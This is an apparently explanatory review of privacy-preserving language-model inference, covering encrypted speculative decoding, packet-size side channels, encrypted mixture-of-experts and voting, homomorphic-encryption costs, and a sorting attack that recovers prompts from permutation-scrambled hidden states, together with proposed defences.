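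The private model produces a probability for each of about 32,000 tokens, but the system needs only the one for the drafted token. The client fetches the company's masked share of that probability by oblivious transfer, which hides the drafted token from the company. The two parties then make one secure comparison per draft. For eight drafts, the check took 1.45 seconds, compared with 28.26 seconds for a direct implementation. A single layer of the private model, Vicuna-7B, took 8.67 seconds, so the check adds little to the total time.

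The speedup depends on how often the private model agrees with the drafted tokens. The client can increase agreement by training the public model on the private model's responses to harmless questions. About a million tokens were enough, which Li and colleagues estimate would cost $10 at typical API prices. The acceptance rate then ranged from 52% to 84%, depending on the models and the task. If each of eight drafted tokens has a 70% chance of acceptance, one pass yields 3.2 tokens on average. Since the pass takes about 1.2 times as long as usual, generation would be about 2.7 times as fast. The measured speedups ranged from 2.1 to 6.0 times across three pairs of models and two network settings.

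The security argument assumes semi-honest parties. The client learns which drafts the private model rejected and the full list of probabilities at the first rejection. Li and colleagues argue that this is less than the client would learn from ordinary encrypted generation, where it receives probabilities for every token.

### What the pattern of accepted drafts reveals

Li and colleagues do not address how to handle rejected drafts in the private model's KV cache. Checking eight drafts adds eight sets of keys and values to the cache, and the system must remove or ignore those of the rejected drafts before the next pass. The simplest way is for the client to tell the company how many drafts to keep, but this would reveal how many tokens each pass had produced.

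*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) shows that this pattern can identify a question. The researchers studied ordinary models that send their answers over encrypted connections, where a larger packet usually means that more drafts were correct. They recorded the packet sizes several times for each of 50 medical questions and trained a classifier to recognise the questions from these sizes.

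With little randomness in the choice of tokens, the classifier identified 77.6% to 100% of the questions, depending on the drafting method. With more randomness, its accuracy against one method, EAGLE, fell to 24%, well above the 2% expected from guessing. The attack was weaker when the attacker did not know the exact questions. A classifier trained on questions about common diseases identified the patient's disease or symptoms in 20% to 40% of cases.

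Padding every packet to the same size almost completely stopped the attack, but made the packets' contents 230 times as large. Random padding needed up to 8.7 times as much data and reduced the attack's accuracy by 70%. Sending the tokens from several passes together added no data and reduced the attack's accuracy by up to 50%.

In encrypted drafting, the client could instead leave the rejected tokens in the cache and supply an encrypted mask that makes attention ignore them. The company would then see eight drafts in every pass and could not tell how many the private model had accepted. However, the cache would grow by all eight drafts in each pass, which would slow later passes. The company could still roughly estimate the answer's length from the number of passes.

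### Sending parts of one model to different servers

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The experts hold most of the weights, so operators often spread them across several servers.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *CipherGenome*, encrypt the data that goes to the experts of a 15.1-billion-parameter model for DNA sequences. It has 24 layers with eight experts each, and every token goes to two of them. The client keeps the DNA sequence, the secret keys, the embedding table, the attention parts and the router. The servers hold the experts, which contain 95.8% of the parameters. Each expert first multiplies the token's vector by two matrices, applies a non-linear function to the results, and multiplies by a third matrix. One layer works as follows:

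1. The client computes attention, chooses two experts for each token and encrypts the tokens' vectors.
2. Each server multiplies the encrypted vectors it receives by its first two matrices and returns the results.
3. The client decrypts them, computes the non-linear function exactly and encrypts the output under a new key.
4. The server multiplies by the third matrix. The client decrypts the results and combines the two experts' outputs.

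The servers know their own weights and never multiply two ciphertexts, so they need neither relinearisation nor bootstrapping. Even if they collude, they cannot read the sequence, because only the client has the keys. This is an advantage over secret sharing, but it depends on public weights. The client has to run 600 million parameters itself, and its GPU used up to 6.3 gibibytes of memory in the tests.

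The system saves time by reusing the random part of a ciphertext. In the toy scheme, suppose this part is always 412 and the server's weight is 2. The client downloads their product, 824, once. To send the number 3 under a fresh key of 5, the client computes 300 + 1 − 412 × 5 = −1,759, which is 241 modulo 1,000. The server doubles this to 482. The client adds 824 × 5 to get 4,602, drops the thousands and reads 6.02. The client must never reuse the key. In a deliberately broken version that used one key for everything, an attacker recovered 98.8% of the input tokens.

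For the whole model, the client downloads 23 gigabytes of these products in advance. The tests then gave the following results for a sequence of 1,024 tokens:

| Version | Time | Data per token |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 1.33 s | 2.95 MB |
| Encrypted, no products in advance | 24.28 s | 31.32 MB |
| Encrypted, products in advance | 6.85 s | 8.94 MB |
| As above, with token counts padded | 8.23 s | 12.09 MB |

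Encryption hardly changed the output. The encrypted system's top prediction matched that of a more precise reference model 94.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for ordinary 16-bit computation.

The times would be longer in practice, because all the programs ran on one machine with two GPUs. At 8.94 megabytes per token, the sequence needs about 9.2 gigabytes of traffic. Sending that much data would take 73 seconds on a 1-gigabit connection, not counting the delay of two exchanges per layer.

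The servers can still see which layer and expert each job is for, whether it is the first or second multiplication, and how many tokens it contains. Using only the token counts, a classifier identified which of 16 organisms a sequence came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy was higher for longer sequences, at 78.8% with 4,096 tokens.

The client can hide the counts by adding dummy tokens until every expert in a layer has as many tokens as the busiest one. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 8.9% for sequences of 1,024 tokens, but required sending 1.38 times as much padded data. For 4,096 tokens, the accuracy was still 23.3%, because the busiest expert's count varies from layer to layer. Padding every job to a fixed size removes this leak completely, but makes the data 2.71 times as large for the 1,024-token sequences.

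Hiding the router's choices would be harder for a chatbot, because it generates one token at a time. Each job would contain a single token, so the servers would see exactly which two experts the router chose for it. Yang and Liu cite earlier research that reconstructed much of a text from such choices alone. To hide them, the client would have to send a job to all eight experts and discard six of the results, which would quadruple the work. The system was not designed for generation, which Yang and Liu leave to future work, along with protection against servers that return wrong results.

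*CipherGenome* divides one model, whose parts were trained together, between servers. To add their separate models as experts, the medical and checking companies would have to train them further and publish their weights.

### Voting on an answer

*SecPE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an encrypted vote to make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. To classify a film review, for example, the user makes several versions of it with different endings, such as "It was" and "All in all, it was", and asks the model to complete each with "good" or "bad". The user encrypts the versions under CKKS. The server runs the same model on each, adds up the encrypted scores for each label and finds the label with the highest total. The user decrypts only the winning label, because sending the totals would reveal more about the model and its training data.

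To find the highest total, *SecPE* uses a polynomial approximation of the sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers, 0 for zero and −1 for negative ones. The larger of two numbers is then:

max(a, b) = (a + b) / 2 + (a − b) / 2 × sign(a − b)

Suppose the totals for four labels are (3, 8, 5, 2). In practice, the server first scales them to lie between 0 and 1.

1. The server rotates the totals by one place, giving (8, 5, 2, 3), and takes the larger number in each slot: (8, 8, 5, 3).
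2. It rotates these by two places, giving (5, 3, 8, 8), and again takes the larger numbers: (8, 8, 8, 8).
3. It subtracts 8 from the original totals, giving (−5, 0, −3, −6), takes the signs and adds 1. The result is (0, 1, 0, 0), which marks the second label.

For 256 labels, the method evaluates the sign function nine times. An earlier system, Phoenix, needs 257 evaluations because it rotates by only one extra place at a time.

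The reported savings are inconsistent. *SecPE* reports a speedup of 35.4 times for this step in its abstract, but 20.8 times for 256 labels in its main text. In a complete run, the step took 891 seconds instead of 2,060, a speedup of only 2.3 times. The paper also puts the total overhead of voting at 2.5% in one place and 3.8% in another, yet states that finding the maximum took longer than running the model. If that statement refers to the 2,060 seconds, the improved step would still add more than 40% to the model's running time.

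*SecPE* was more accurate than an encrypted model with a single prompt on five of six tasks with deliberately misleading inputs. On film reviews, for example, it scored 61.3%, compared with 53.8% for the single-prompt model. It did worse on the sixth task and on most of the ordinary inputs. The two systems also used different training methods, so voting may not explain the whole difference. Encryption lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same vote in plaintext.

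Prompting one model in several ways can correct errors that depend on wording, but not errors it makes regardless of wording. If the medical model learned an outdated dose, it will probably give that dose every time. A vote among models from different companies could correct the error if the other models did not share it.

For this kind of vote, the companies must first produce results under the same key, either the hospital's or a threshold key, with the labels in the same slots. This is easy to arrange for a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". To vote on each token of an answer, the models would also need a common vocabulary or an encrypted conversion between their vocabularies.

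The companies must also put their scores on a common scale. Suppose one model gives "safe" 12 points and "unsafe" 4, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 and 2. Adding the scores gives "safe" 14 points and "unsafe" 9, although two of the three models prefer "unsafe". To prevent this, each company could find its model's highest-scoring answer under encryption and submit one vote for it. The server would then count one vote for "safe" and two for "unsafe". This takes one extra search for a maximum per model, but the companies can run these searches at the same time.

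The hospital would also have to decide how much of the result to decrypt. If it sees only the winning label, it can't distinguish a unanimous verdict from a split one, which a doctor might want to know. Decrypting the totals would show the split without naming the company that disagreed. The server also can't check the encrypted votes, so a company could submit 100 votes for "safe" instead of one. Each company would have to prove that its encrypted vote contains a single 1 and otherwise only zeros, and *SecPE* includes no such proof because one server does all the counting.

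## What encrypted inference costs for one model and for several

Each of the three companies has to run a transformer on ciphertexts or shares, however they divide the hospital's question. With homomorphic encryption on current GPUs, a model with seven or eight billion parameters takes between 20 seconds and six minutes to process a short encrypted question, then at least half a minute to generate each token of its answer. Generation speed matters most when models collaborate, because they generate text for each other as well as for the hospital.

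### Timings for models with seven or eight billion parameters

In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) ran layers of Llama-2-7B under CKKS on eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. They report 85 seconds to process a prompt of 4,096 tokens and 33 seconds for each output token. The client encrypts only the last 128 tokens of the prompt. The rest is public, so the server computes the keys and values for that part in plaintext, and attention to it takes much less computation. A hospital could put treatment guidelines in the public part and about a hundred words on the patient in the encrypted part.

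Park and colleagues estimated both times by timing one of the model's 32 layers and multiplying by 32. That layer took 2.659 seconds for the prompt and 1.025 seconds for an output token. The 33 seconds per output token excludes the time needed to choose the token.

The system aims for 12-bit precision, meaning errors of about 1/4,096. To check that this is enough, Park and colleagues added errors of that size to an unencrypted copy of the model and measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. It stayed at 5.49. They also had to reduce some extreme values, since polynomial approximations need more computation over wide ranges. Llama models produce very large numbers at the first occurrence of certain tokens, so the server puts such tokens at the start of every prompt and computes their keys and values in advance. This cut the largest input to normalisation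 from 2,244 to 7.65 without retraining.

Themis, an open-source system that Fan and colleagues published in September 2026, ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B in sequence. On one H100, a data-centre GPU, it took 366.4 seconds to process a fully encrypted 128-token prompt and used 58.9 GiB of GPU memory. In a test without encryption, its approximations raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 on eight short samples. Fan and colleagues don't report perplexity under encryption, but one encrypted prompt produced the expected next token in all three attempts.

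*TurboFHE*, from November 2026, processes a prompt with the same number of encrypted tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100, 25.3 seconds on eight H100s, and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards. The system reuses the approximations of an earlier design, Sylph, and gains its speed by planning how to split the work among GPUs.

*Cachemir* takes just under 100 seconds to generate each token with Llama-3-8B. *ROSETTA* (2026) combines CKKS with TFHE, a homomorphic scheme that can look up values in a table. On a GPU, *ROSETTA* takes 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token, depending on the model and context length. This range covers three models, the largest of which is Llama-3-8B, and contexts of 512 to about 8,000 tokens.

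Ordinary inference is thousands of times faster. To write a token, a GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per weight, Llama-2-7B takes up 14 gigabytes, and an RTX 4090 reads about one terabyte per second, so each token takes at least 14 milliseconds. Reading a prompt of 128 tokens takes little longer, because the GPU can use each weight for all the tokens at once. The last column of the table gives this minimum for a single GPU of the same type:

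| System, model and hardware | Step | Encrypted | Ordinary minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, eight RTX 4090s | Read 128 encrypted tokens after 3,968 public ones | 85 s | 14 ms |
| Park and colleagues, same model and hardware | Write one token | 33 s | 14 ms |
| Fan and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, one H100 | Read 128 encrypted tokens | 366 s | 5 ms |
| *TurboFHE*, Llama-3-8B, one H100 | Read 128 encrypted tokens | 94.5 s | 5 ms |
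| *TurboFHE*, Llama-3-8B, eight RTX PRO 6000s | Read 128 encrypted tokens | 21.6 s | 10 ms |

By this estimate, encryption makes the models roughly 2,000 to 75,000 times slower, not counting the extra GPUs. The true ratios are somewhat lower because unencrypted models take slightly longer in practice than the minimum time used here.

### Why published speedups are hard to compare

It would be a mistake to rank these systems by the table. Park and colleagues encrypt a small part of a long prompt, Fan and colleagues use one GPU instead of eight, and *TurboFHE* does not write an answer. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, checked how common such differences are. They recorded the test conditions of 62 systems published since 2022 and compared all 1,891 possible pairs. A pair counted as directly comparable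 only if the two papers matched on eight points:

- what the system protects
- the assumed attacker and the number and roles of the parties
- the type of model and task
- how far the designers changed or approximated the model
- which stages the reported cost includes
- whether the cost is an average over a batch of inputs
- the speed of the network
- whether the papers report enough detail to check

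Only 395 pairs of papers tested a similar type of model and task. Requiring a similar degree of approximation left 277, and also requiring the same attacker, protection and cost stages left 58. One pair met all eight criteria, because one team had reimplemented the other's system. Even those two papers differ in whether they include the user's preparation time in the total.

Nexus's published time of 52 seconds per token can't be compared directly with *Cachemir*'s 100 seconds, because Nexus processes 32 inputs together and divides the total time by 32. Das and colleagues calculate that a single query would take about 28 minutes. The 52-second figure is useful to a laboratory with 32 reports to process under one key, but a doctor with one urgent question would wait about 28 minutes.

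Speedups also have several causes. Das and colleagues found that better cryptography contributed to the gains in 49 of the 62 papers but was never the only cause. Software alone can make a large difference. *Thor* reported 602 seconds for BERT-Base on an A100 GPU, while *TurboFHE* ran Thor's published algorithm on one A100 in 24.6 seconds. A paper's measurements of a rival system can differ just as much from the rival's own. *ROSETTA* reports being 1.4 to 2 times as fast as *Cachemir*, which implies that *Cachemir* took over nine minutes per token in the slowest test. Longer contexts and different hardware may explain the difference from the figure *Cachemir* reports.

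The exact counts depend on human judgement. The parties' roles are part of the test that ruled out the most pairs, but when Das and colleagues had a language model read the papers independently, its record of those roles matched theirs in only 63% of cases. They checked the disagreements against the papers and corrected 4% of all entries. The general finding seems sound, since treating every missing detail as a match would raise the number of comparable pairs only from 1 to 93.

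### What limits each approach

The largest conventional model that anyone has run with full cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters, a record that dates from 2024. Das and colleagues projected the costs of four systems to a model with 70 billion:

| Approach | System | Time per token | Traffic per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function secret sharing with a dealer | Sigma | 115 s, excluding preparation | 58 GB |
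| Secret sharing among three servers | PUMA | 27 min | 21 GB |
| Homomorphic encryption with secret sharing | BumbleBee | 2.3 h | 18 GB |
| Homomorphic encryption alone | Nexus | 4 h, or 7.6 min in a batch of 32 | not projected |

These are extrapolations from models of 7 to 13 billion parameters under each system's own conditions, so they are better for judging the scale of the problem than for ranking the systems.

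Computation and memory limit homomorphic encryption, and designers can often trade one for the other. Before multiplying a ciphertext by the model's weights, the server must convert the weights into CKKS plaintexts. When Fan and colleagues adapted Thor's layout to Llama-3-8B, this conversion took 28 of the 44 seconds spent on matrix multiplication in one layer. Converting the weights in advance would have saved that time but required storing 425,984 plaintexts per layer. Themis instead uses each converted weight for several ciphertexts, which cut the conversion time to about one second per layer.

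Network traffic limits the speed of secret sharing and hybrid systems. Sending the projected 18 to 58 gigabytes per token over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take 24 to 77 minutes, however fast the servers were. Sigma's dealer would also have to deliver about 1.4 terabytes of one-time keys per query, which would take 20 minutes even at 9.4 gigabits per second.

Each round of communication takes longer when the parties are far apart. With *EncFormer*, raising the network delay from 4 to 80 milliseconds nearly doubled the time for BERT-Base, to 8.9 minutes. A purely homomorphic system avoids this delay within the model's computation, but it may still need the hospital to choose each token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* found that leaving this choice to the client saved only 2.2% of the server's time per token. The client had to stay online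 for 4.72 hours to generate 16 tokens with GPT-2 small.

**Accuracy** depends more on how much the designers change the model than on the type of encryption. Close approximations of the model's original functions have reduced accuracy only slightly in tests so far, while replacing them with simpler functions usually means retraining the model for each task. Much of the evidence for large models comes from unencrypted simulations, because running a full set of test questions under encryption would take too long.

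The monetary cost of homomorphic systems comes mostly from computing time. At 33 seconds per token on eight GPUs, a 200-token answer uses 14.7 GPU-hours. At a rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, that costs about $15. The minimum for the same answer without encryption is 2.8 seconds on one GPU, which costs less than a tenth of a cent.

### An estimate for three models

Suppose three models discuss a case in two rounds, and each writes one 200-token message per round. At 33 seconds per token, generating all 1,200 tokens under encryption takes 11 hours. Without encryption, it would take at least 17 seconds.

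The estimate assumes that:

- each company runs a model like Llama-2-7B on its own eight RTX 4090s
- the models write one at a time
- all ciphertexts are under one key and the models share a vocabulary
- choosing the tokens takes no time

Dropping the last assumption would add between three minutes and a little over an hour, judging by the separate tests of Hyperion and CutMax.

The 11 hours do not include reading. A message of 200 tokens fills two blocks of 128, so a model takes about 170 seconds to read it. If the models take turns in a fixed order and read everything written before their own turn, they read nine messages in total, which takes about 25 minutes. Reading the original question adds four minutes. Some of this reading can happen while another model is writing.

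This system would probably take longer in practice, because Park and colleagues measured attention to a context that was almost entirely public, with only 128 encrypted tokens. By the last message, the model would have more than a thousand encrypted tokens in its context, which would slow attention down.

If all three models wrote at the same time, each round would take as long as one message, and the discussion would take 3 hours and 40 minutes. It would still use 88 GPU-hours, and no model could respond to the others until the next round. Parallel writing would suit a vote but not the hospital's original plan, in which the checking model needs the finished draft. Adding GPUs to each model would save little time, since going from four to eight only cut the time per token from 38 to 33 seconds.

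Shorter messages would save more time. A model reads a block of 128 tokens in 85 seconds, or 0.7 seconds per token, which is about fifty times faster than it writes. The medical model could write a 200-token draft in 1 hour and 50 minutes. The checking model could then read the record and the draft in three blocks, taking a little over four minutes, and answer with a single token for "safe" or "unsafe". The whole exchange would take just under two hours.

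The same difference could make it worthwhile to have a small public model draft the text. If the private model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 70%, checking a block of 128 yields 3.3 tokens on average. At 85 seconds per block, each token would take 26 seconds instead of 33, or 14 seconds with 84% acceptance. The hospital would have to stay online to supply the drafts, and someone would have to build this combination for CKKS.

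Secret sharing would instead require large amounts of key material. According to figures that Das and colleagues collected, Sigma needs at least 23 seconds and 255 gigabytes of keys per token for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, the discussion would take 7.7 hours, excluding preparation, and use about 300 terabytes of keys.

### Dedicated chips

Engineers have also tried to speed up homomorphic encryption with ASICs, chips made for one purpose, and FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits. *TurboFHE* cites ASIC and FPGA work on basic operations such as key switching and bootstrapping. Designers often simulate an ASIC before it is manufactured, so its reported speed may be a prediction and should not be compared with a measured GPU time.

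Making a basic operation faster speeds up the whole model by a smaller factor, which depends on the operation's share of the total time. In Fan and colleagues' test of one Llama layer, bootstrapping took 2.3 of 11.1 seconds, so a chip that made it instant would save only 21% of the time. In the GPT-2 system that keeps the client offline, each token takes 544 seconds, of which 395 go to 1,072 bootstraps of 0.368 seconds each. Here the same chip would save 73%.

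Measurements on existing GPUs suggest that such a chip would need fast integer arithmetic and fast links to other chips. One RTX PRO 6000 ran *TurboFHE*'s Llama test in 85.3 seconds, compared with 94.5 for an H100, despite having half the memory bandwidth. This is probably because it performs integer arithmetic, which CKKS relies on, at more than three times the H100's rate. Spreading one bootstrap over eight H100s cut its time from 18.8 to 11.5 milliseconds, but extra GPUs brought no improvement on RTX 4090s, which have much slower links.

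### Encrypted state-space models

Another way to cut the cost is to replace the transformer. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of attention scores a transformer has to compute. A state-space model instead reads the tokens in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, called its state. In simplified form, token k updates the state h as follows:

hₖ = aₖhₖ₋₁ + sₖ

Here aₖ sets how much of the old state to keep, and sₖ adds information from the new token. The work grows only linearly with the length of the text. But under encryption, 2,048 updates would need 2,048 successive multiplications, far more than CKKS allows without bootstrapping.

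*FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining the updates before applying them. If one token's update halves the state and adds 3, and the next halves it and adds 1, the combined update divides the state by four and adds 2.5. The system can merge pairs of updates into groups of four, then eight, and so on, so the number of successive multiplications grows with the logarithm of the length. *FESC* handles blocks of 1,024 tokens this way with 22 levels and no bootstrapping. Like the same group's *EncFormer*, it combines CKKS with secret sharing between client and server.

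Zhu and colleagues ran *FESC* on one A100 GPU, where a 12-layer model with 84 million parameters took 77.3 minutes to classify a 2,048-token document. *AEGIS* reported 83.9 minutes for a transformer of similar size on four GPUs, so *FESC* used less than a quarter of the GPU time. The advantage disappears for short texts. With 128 tokens, *FESC* took 4.4 minutes and *EncFormer* took 2.2.

Encryption itself barely affected accuracy. Zhu and colleagues compared encrypted and unencrypted runs of the same simplified model on a tenth of the test documents, and the scores differed by less than half a percentage point in every test. Simplifying the functions lowered scores by up to 1.6 points on the full test sets, although the simplified model beat an ordinary BERT-Base in eight of nine comparisons.

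The remaining weakness is traffic, since a 2,048-token document requires 73.8 gigabytes, which would take 98 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. *FESC* also only classifies documents, and Zhu and colleagues leave text generation to future work. A state-space model that generated text could keep its fixed-size state instead of a KV cache that grows with every token.

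## Scrambling hidden states instead of encrypting them

Scrambling avoids most of the overhead of encryption. The user shuffles the numbers sent to the server, the model's owner rearranges the weights to match, and an ordinary GPU runs the model at close to its usual speed. However, the server still receives the original values, only in an unknown order. In 2025, researchers recovered nearly every test prompt from numbers shuffled this way. Newer schemes resist that attack better, but none has a security proof comparable to that of standard encryption.

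### Why a shuffled model gives the same answer

A linear layer multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds the products. Suppose the hidden state is (5, −1, 2) and the weights are (1, 2, 3). The sum is 5 − 2 + 6 = 9. Moving the last number to the front in both lists gives (2, 5, −1) and (3, 1, 2), and the sum is still 6 + 5 − 2 = 9.

For a whole layer, let π be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a hidden state x by π shuffles its numbers, and multiplying by the transpose πᵀ puts them back. The owner replaces the weight matrix W with πᵀWρ, where ρ is another permutation:

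(xπ)(πᵀWρ) = x(ππᵀ)Wρ = (xW)ρ

The output is correct but in the order set by ρ. The owner builds ρᵀ into the next layer's weights to undo this reordering.

Permutations are also compatible with the other steps of a transformer. ReLU and GELU treat each number separately, so the order doesn't matter. The mean and standard deviation in layer normalisation are the same in any order, so the owner only has to shuffle the learned scales and shifts to match. In attention, the permutations of the queries and keys cancel out, so the scores are correct, but the server sees them unscrambled.

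Rotations hide more because they change the numbers. For example, a quarter turn changes (3, 4) into (−4, 3). A rotation matrix R also satisfies RRᵀ = I, so the algebra for a linear layer still works. RMSNorm, the normalisation in Llama models, divides a vector by a number that depends only on its length, which a rotation does not change. The owner must first move RMSNorm's learned scales into the next weight matrix. Ordinary layer normalisation subtracts the mean, which the quarter turn changes from 3.5 to −0.5.

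Rotating a vector before ReLU also gives a different result from rotating it afterward. ReLU leaves (3, 4) unchanged, but if the vector is first rotated by 90 degrees to (−4, 3), ReLU turns it into (0, 3). A scheme can rotate the hidden states between layers, but it has to undo the rotation before ReLU or GELU, so the server sees values there that are at best permuted. Rotation also preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, so an attacker who knows the weights could look for matching lengths and angles.

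### STIP and its three parties

The most developed permutation scheme is *STIP*, which Yuan, Zhang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. It separates the company that develops a model from the company that runs it. In the hospital's case, the medical company would develop the model and rent servers from a cloud provider.

1. The medical company generates the permutations and shuffles its weights. It sends the shuffled model to the cloud provider.
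2. It gives the hospital the embedding table and two permutations, one for the input and one for the output. It keeps the permutations used inside the layers to itself.
3. The hospital looks up its tokens' embeddings, shuffles each one and sends them to the cloud provider.
4. The cloud provider runs the shuffled model with ordinary software, including a KV cache that holds shuffled keys and values.
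5. The hospital receives scores for the next token in shuffled order, restores the order and chooses a token.

The medical company knows the permutations but never receives the hospital's shuffled data, while the cloud provider receives it but doesn't know the permutations. Together they could read the question, so the scheme assumes that they do not collude. It also assumes that all three parties are semi-honest.

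STIP permutes the numbers within each token's vector and leaves the tokens in order. Shuffling the tokens would also require shuffling the mask that stops each token from attending to later ones. The server could then work out the new order by comparing the shuffled mask with the normal one.

The shuffled model's results were identical to the original's apart from rounding. In tests on models with up to 70 billion parameters, both versions chose the same top answer for all 10,000 samples per model. With LLaMA2-7B, STIP had a latency of 31.7 milliseconds. Each generated token took about 30 milliseconds over a wired connection, compared with 12 without protection, and about 510 over a slow wireless one. The extra time comes mainly from sending embeddings and scores between the hospital and the cloud provider.

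Yuan and colleagues also used STIP for three months in a commercial service that answers questions about private documents. The service ran their own 70-billion-parameter model and processed more than 100 million tokens. Latency rose by only 12%, to about 105 milliseconds per token. Users reported no privacy incidents, but this is weak evidence of security because they could not tell if a server unscrambled their prompts.

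### Recovering a prompt without finding the permutation

In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) found that the numbers in a hidden state identify the token in any order. Yuan and colleagues argue that a server has only a 1 in 4,096! chance of guessing the permutation for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, but an attacker can identify the token without knowing the permutation.

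Their vocabulary-matching attack tries every token in the vocabulary and computes the hidden state that each would produce. It then sorts the numbers in each candidate and in the shuffled vector, which removes the effect of the permutation. Suppose the server sees (4.01, −1.00, 2.02), which becomes (−1.00, 2.02, 4.01) when sorted:

| Candidate token | Hidden state | Sorted | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
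| kidney | (2, 4, −1) | (−1, 2, 4) | 0.03 |
| heart | (−1, 5, 2) | (−1, 2, 5) | 1.01 |
| liver | (4, −2, 3) | (−2, 3, 4) | 1.99 |

The token is "kidney". The match is not exact because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The attack therefore accepts any candidate whose difference falls below a small threshold.

The attacker then keeps "kidney" as the first token and tries every possible second token. This works because each token in most current language models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the second hidden state does not depend on later tokens. For a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a 50-token prompt, the attacker needs at most 12.8 million trials, whereas trying every possible prompt would take 256,000⁵⁰.

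Thomas and colleagues made the search faster by having a language model suggest likely tokens first. This cut the average number of candidates per position from half the vocabulary to about 100. Decoding a 50-token prompt then typically took around two minutes.

They tested the attack on Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens for each setting. The table shows how many prompts they recovered without a single error. In the shuffled versions, each hidden state had its own permutation and the tokens were also out of order:

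| Layer | Gemma, not shuffled | Gemma, shuffled | Llama, not shuffled | Llama, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.4% |
| 6 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 97.8% |
| 11 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 98.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 98.8% |
| 21 | 100% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 26 | 100% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.6% |

Going deeper into the network therefore offers almost no protection. A few tests with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

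Thomas and colleagues conclude that the attack breaks STIP, Centaur and PermLLM. The conclusion is less clear for PermLLM, which combines permutations with secret sharing. *PermLLM* (2024) acknowledges that an attacker could match the shuffled numbers against every possible input, but says this would take exponential computing power. The attack shows that it does not. However, the paper also states that the user receives the shuffled numbers, not the model's provider. In that case, decoding them would only tell the user what the user had typed.

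### Does the attack work on STIP?

Thomas and colleagues analysed an earlier version of STIP, a preprint that Das and colleagues date to 2023. They shuffled the hidden states of two open models whose weights they knew, without running the STIP software, and argued that a STIP server is in a similar position.

The main difference is that a STIP server has only the shuffled weights and no embedding table. It can still run the shuffled model on candidate tokens if it has their shuffled embeddings. Thomas and colleagues suggest two ways to get them. If the model reuses its embedding table as the last weight matrix, as many do, the server already holds them. Otherwise, the server could collect them from the requests it receives.

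If the model's weights are public, the attack should be even easier. The hospital sends shuffled embeddings, so the server could sort the numbers in each one and look for a match in the public embedding table with each row sorted, without running the model. (If the model adds position information to the embeddings, the server would also have to try each position.) This applies to one of STIP's test cases, a campus chatbot that runs the public LLaMA2-7B.

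The 2026 paper does not cite the vocabulary-matching attack. It acknowledges that a permutation preserves the set of numbers, but says that STIP avoids the problem "by applying permutation to intermediate activations rather than the original data". However, the attack decodes hidden states, which are intermediate activations.

Yuan and colleagues consider a server that poses as a customer to obtain the embedding table and the permutations. They propose giving customers different permutations and changing them regularly. That would make stolen permutations useless for reading other customers' data, but a sorting attack works whatever the permutation, so a server that obtained the embedding table from one account could use it against every customer. They also describe the table as not sensitive because OpenAI has released its own, but the release they cite is tiktoken, which splits text into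 tokens and contains no embeddings.

The 2026 version adds an optional trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor. The TEE multiplies each token's embedding by a random number that changes with every request. This is mainly meant to protect the model if the server and a customer work together. The TEE would do little to stop sorting, because layer normalisation removes the random factor. Yuan and colleagues' proof shows that, after the first normalisation, the server holds the same permuted vectors as it would without the TEE. Their tests of the TEE covered attempts to copy or retrain the model, but not attempts to read a prompt.

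They also offer a statistical argument based on distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of numbers are related. They measured a distance correlation between original and shuffled embeddings of 0.14 for vectors of 128 numbers and 0.017 for vectors of 8,192. They also cite a theorem that a vector multiplied by a random matrix and then permuted is, on average, no more correlated with the original than a single randomly weighted sum of the original's numbers.

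Thomas and colleagues reply that a single sum may be enough to identify a token. They also prove that a weakly correlated pair of variables can allow almost exact reconstruction when a more strongly correlated pair does not. A shuffled vector can look unrelated to the original and still match only one word in the vocabulary. The theorem also treats each token separately, while the attack uses the links between tokens.

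### Adding noise to the shuffled numbers

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the model or its input would stop the attack. They scored the recovered text by its overlap with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The results below are for Gemma, at the layer where the attack worked best:

| Change | Overlap, not shuffled | Overlap, numbers shuffled | Performance of the model |
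|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of 0.01 added to embeddings | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise of 0.1 added to embeddings | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector placed before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.75 | 97.6% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.83 | 92.2% |

(Scores slightly above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation.)

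A little noise and a little shuffling together nearly stopped the attack without harming the model, though neither is enough alone. This is probably because the hidden states of different tokens contain similar sets of numbers. These hidden states are close together once sorted, so a little noise can make the wrong token look like the best match. Thomas and colleagues call the combination a potential solution but warn that an improved attack might defeat it.

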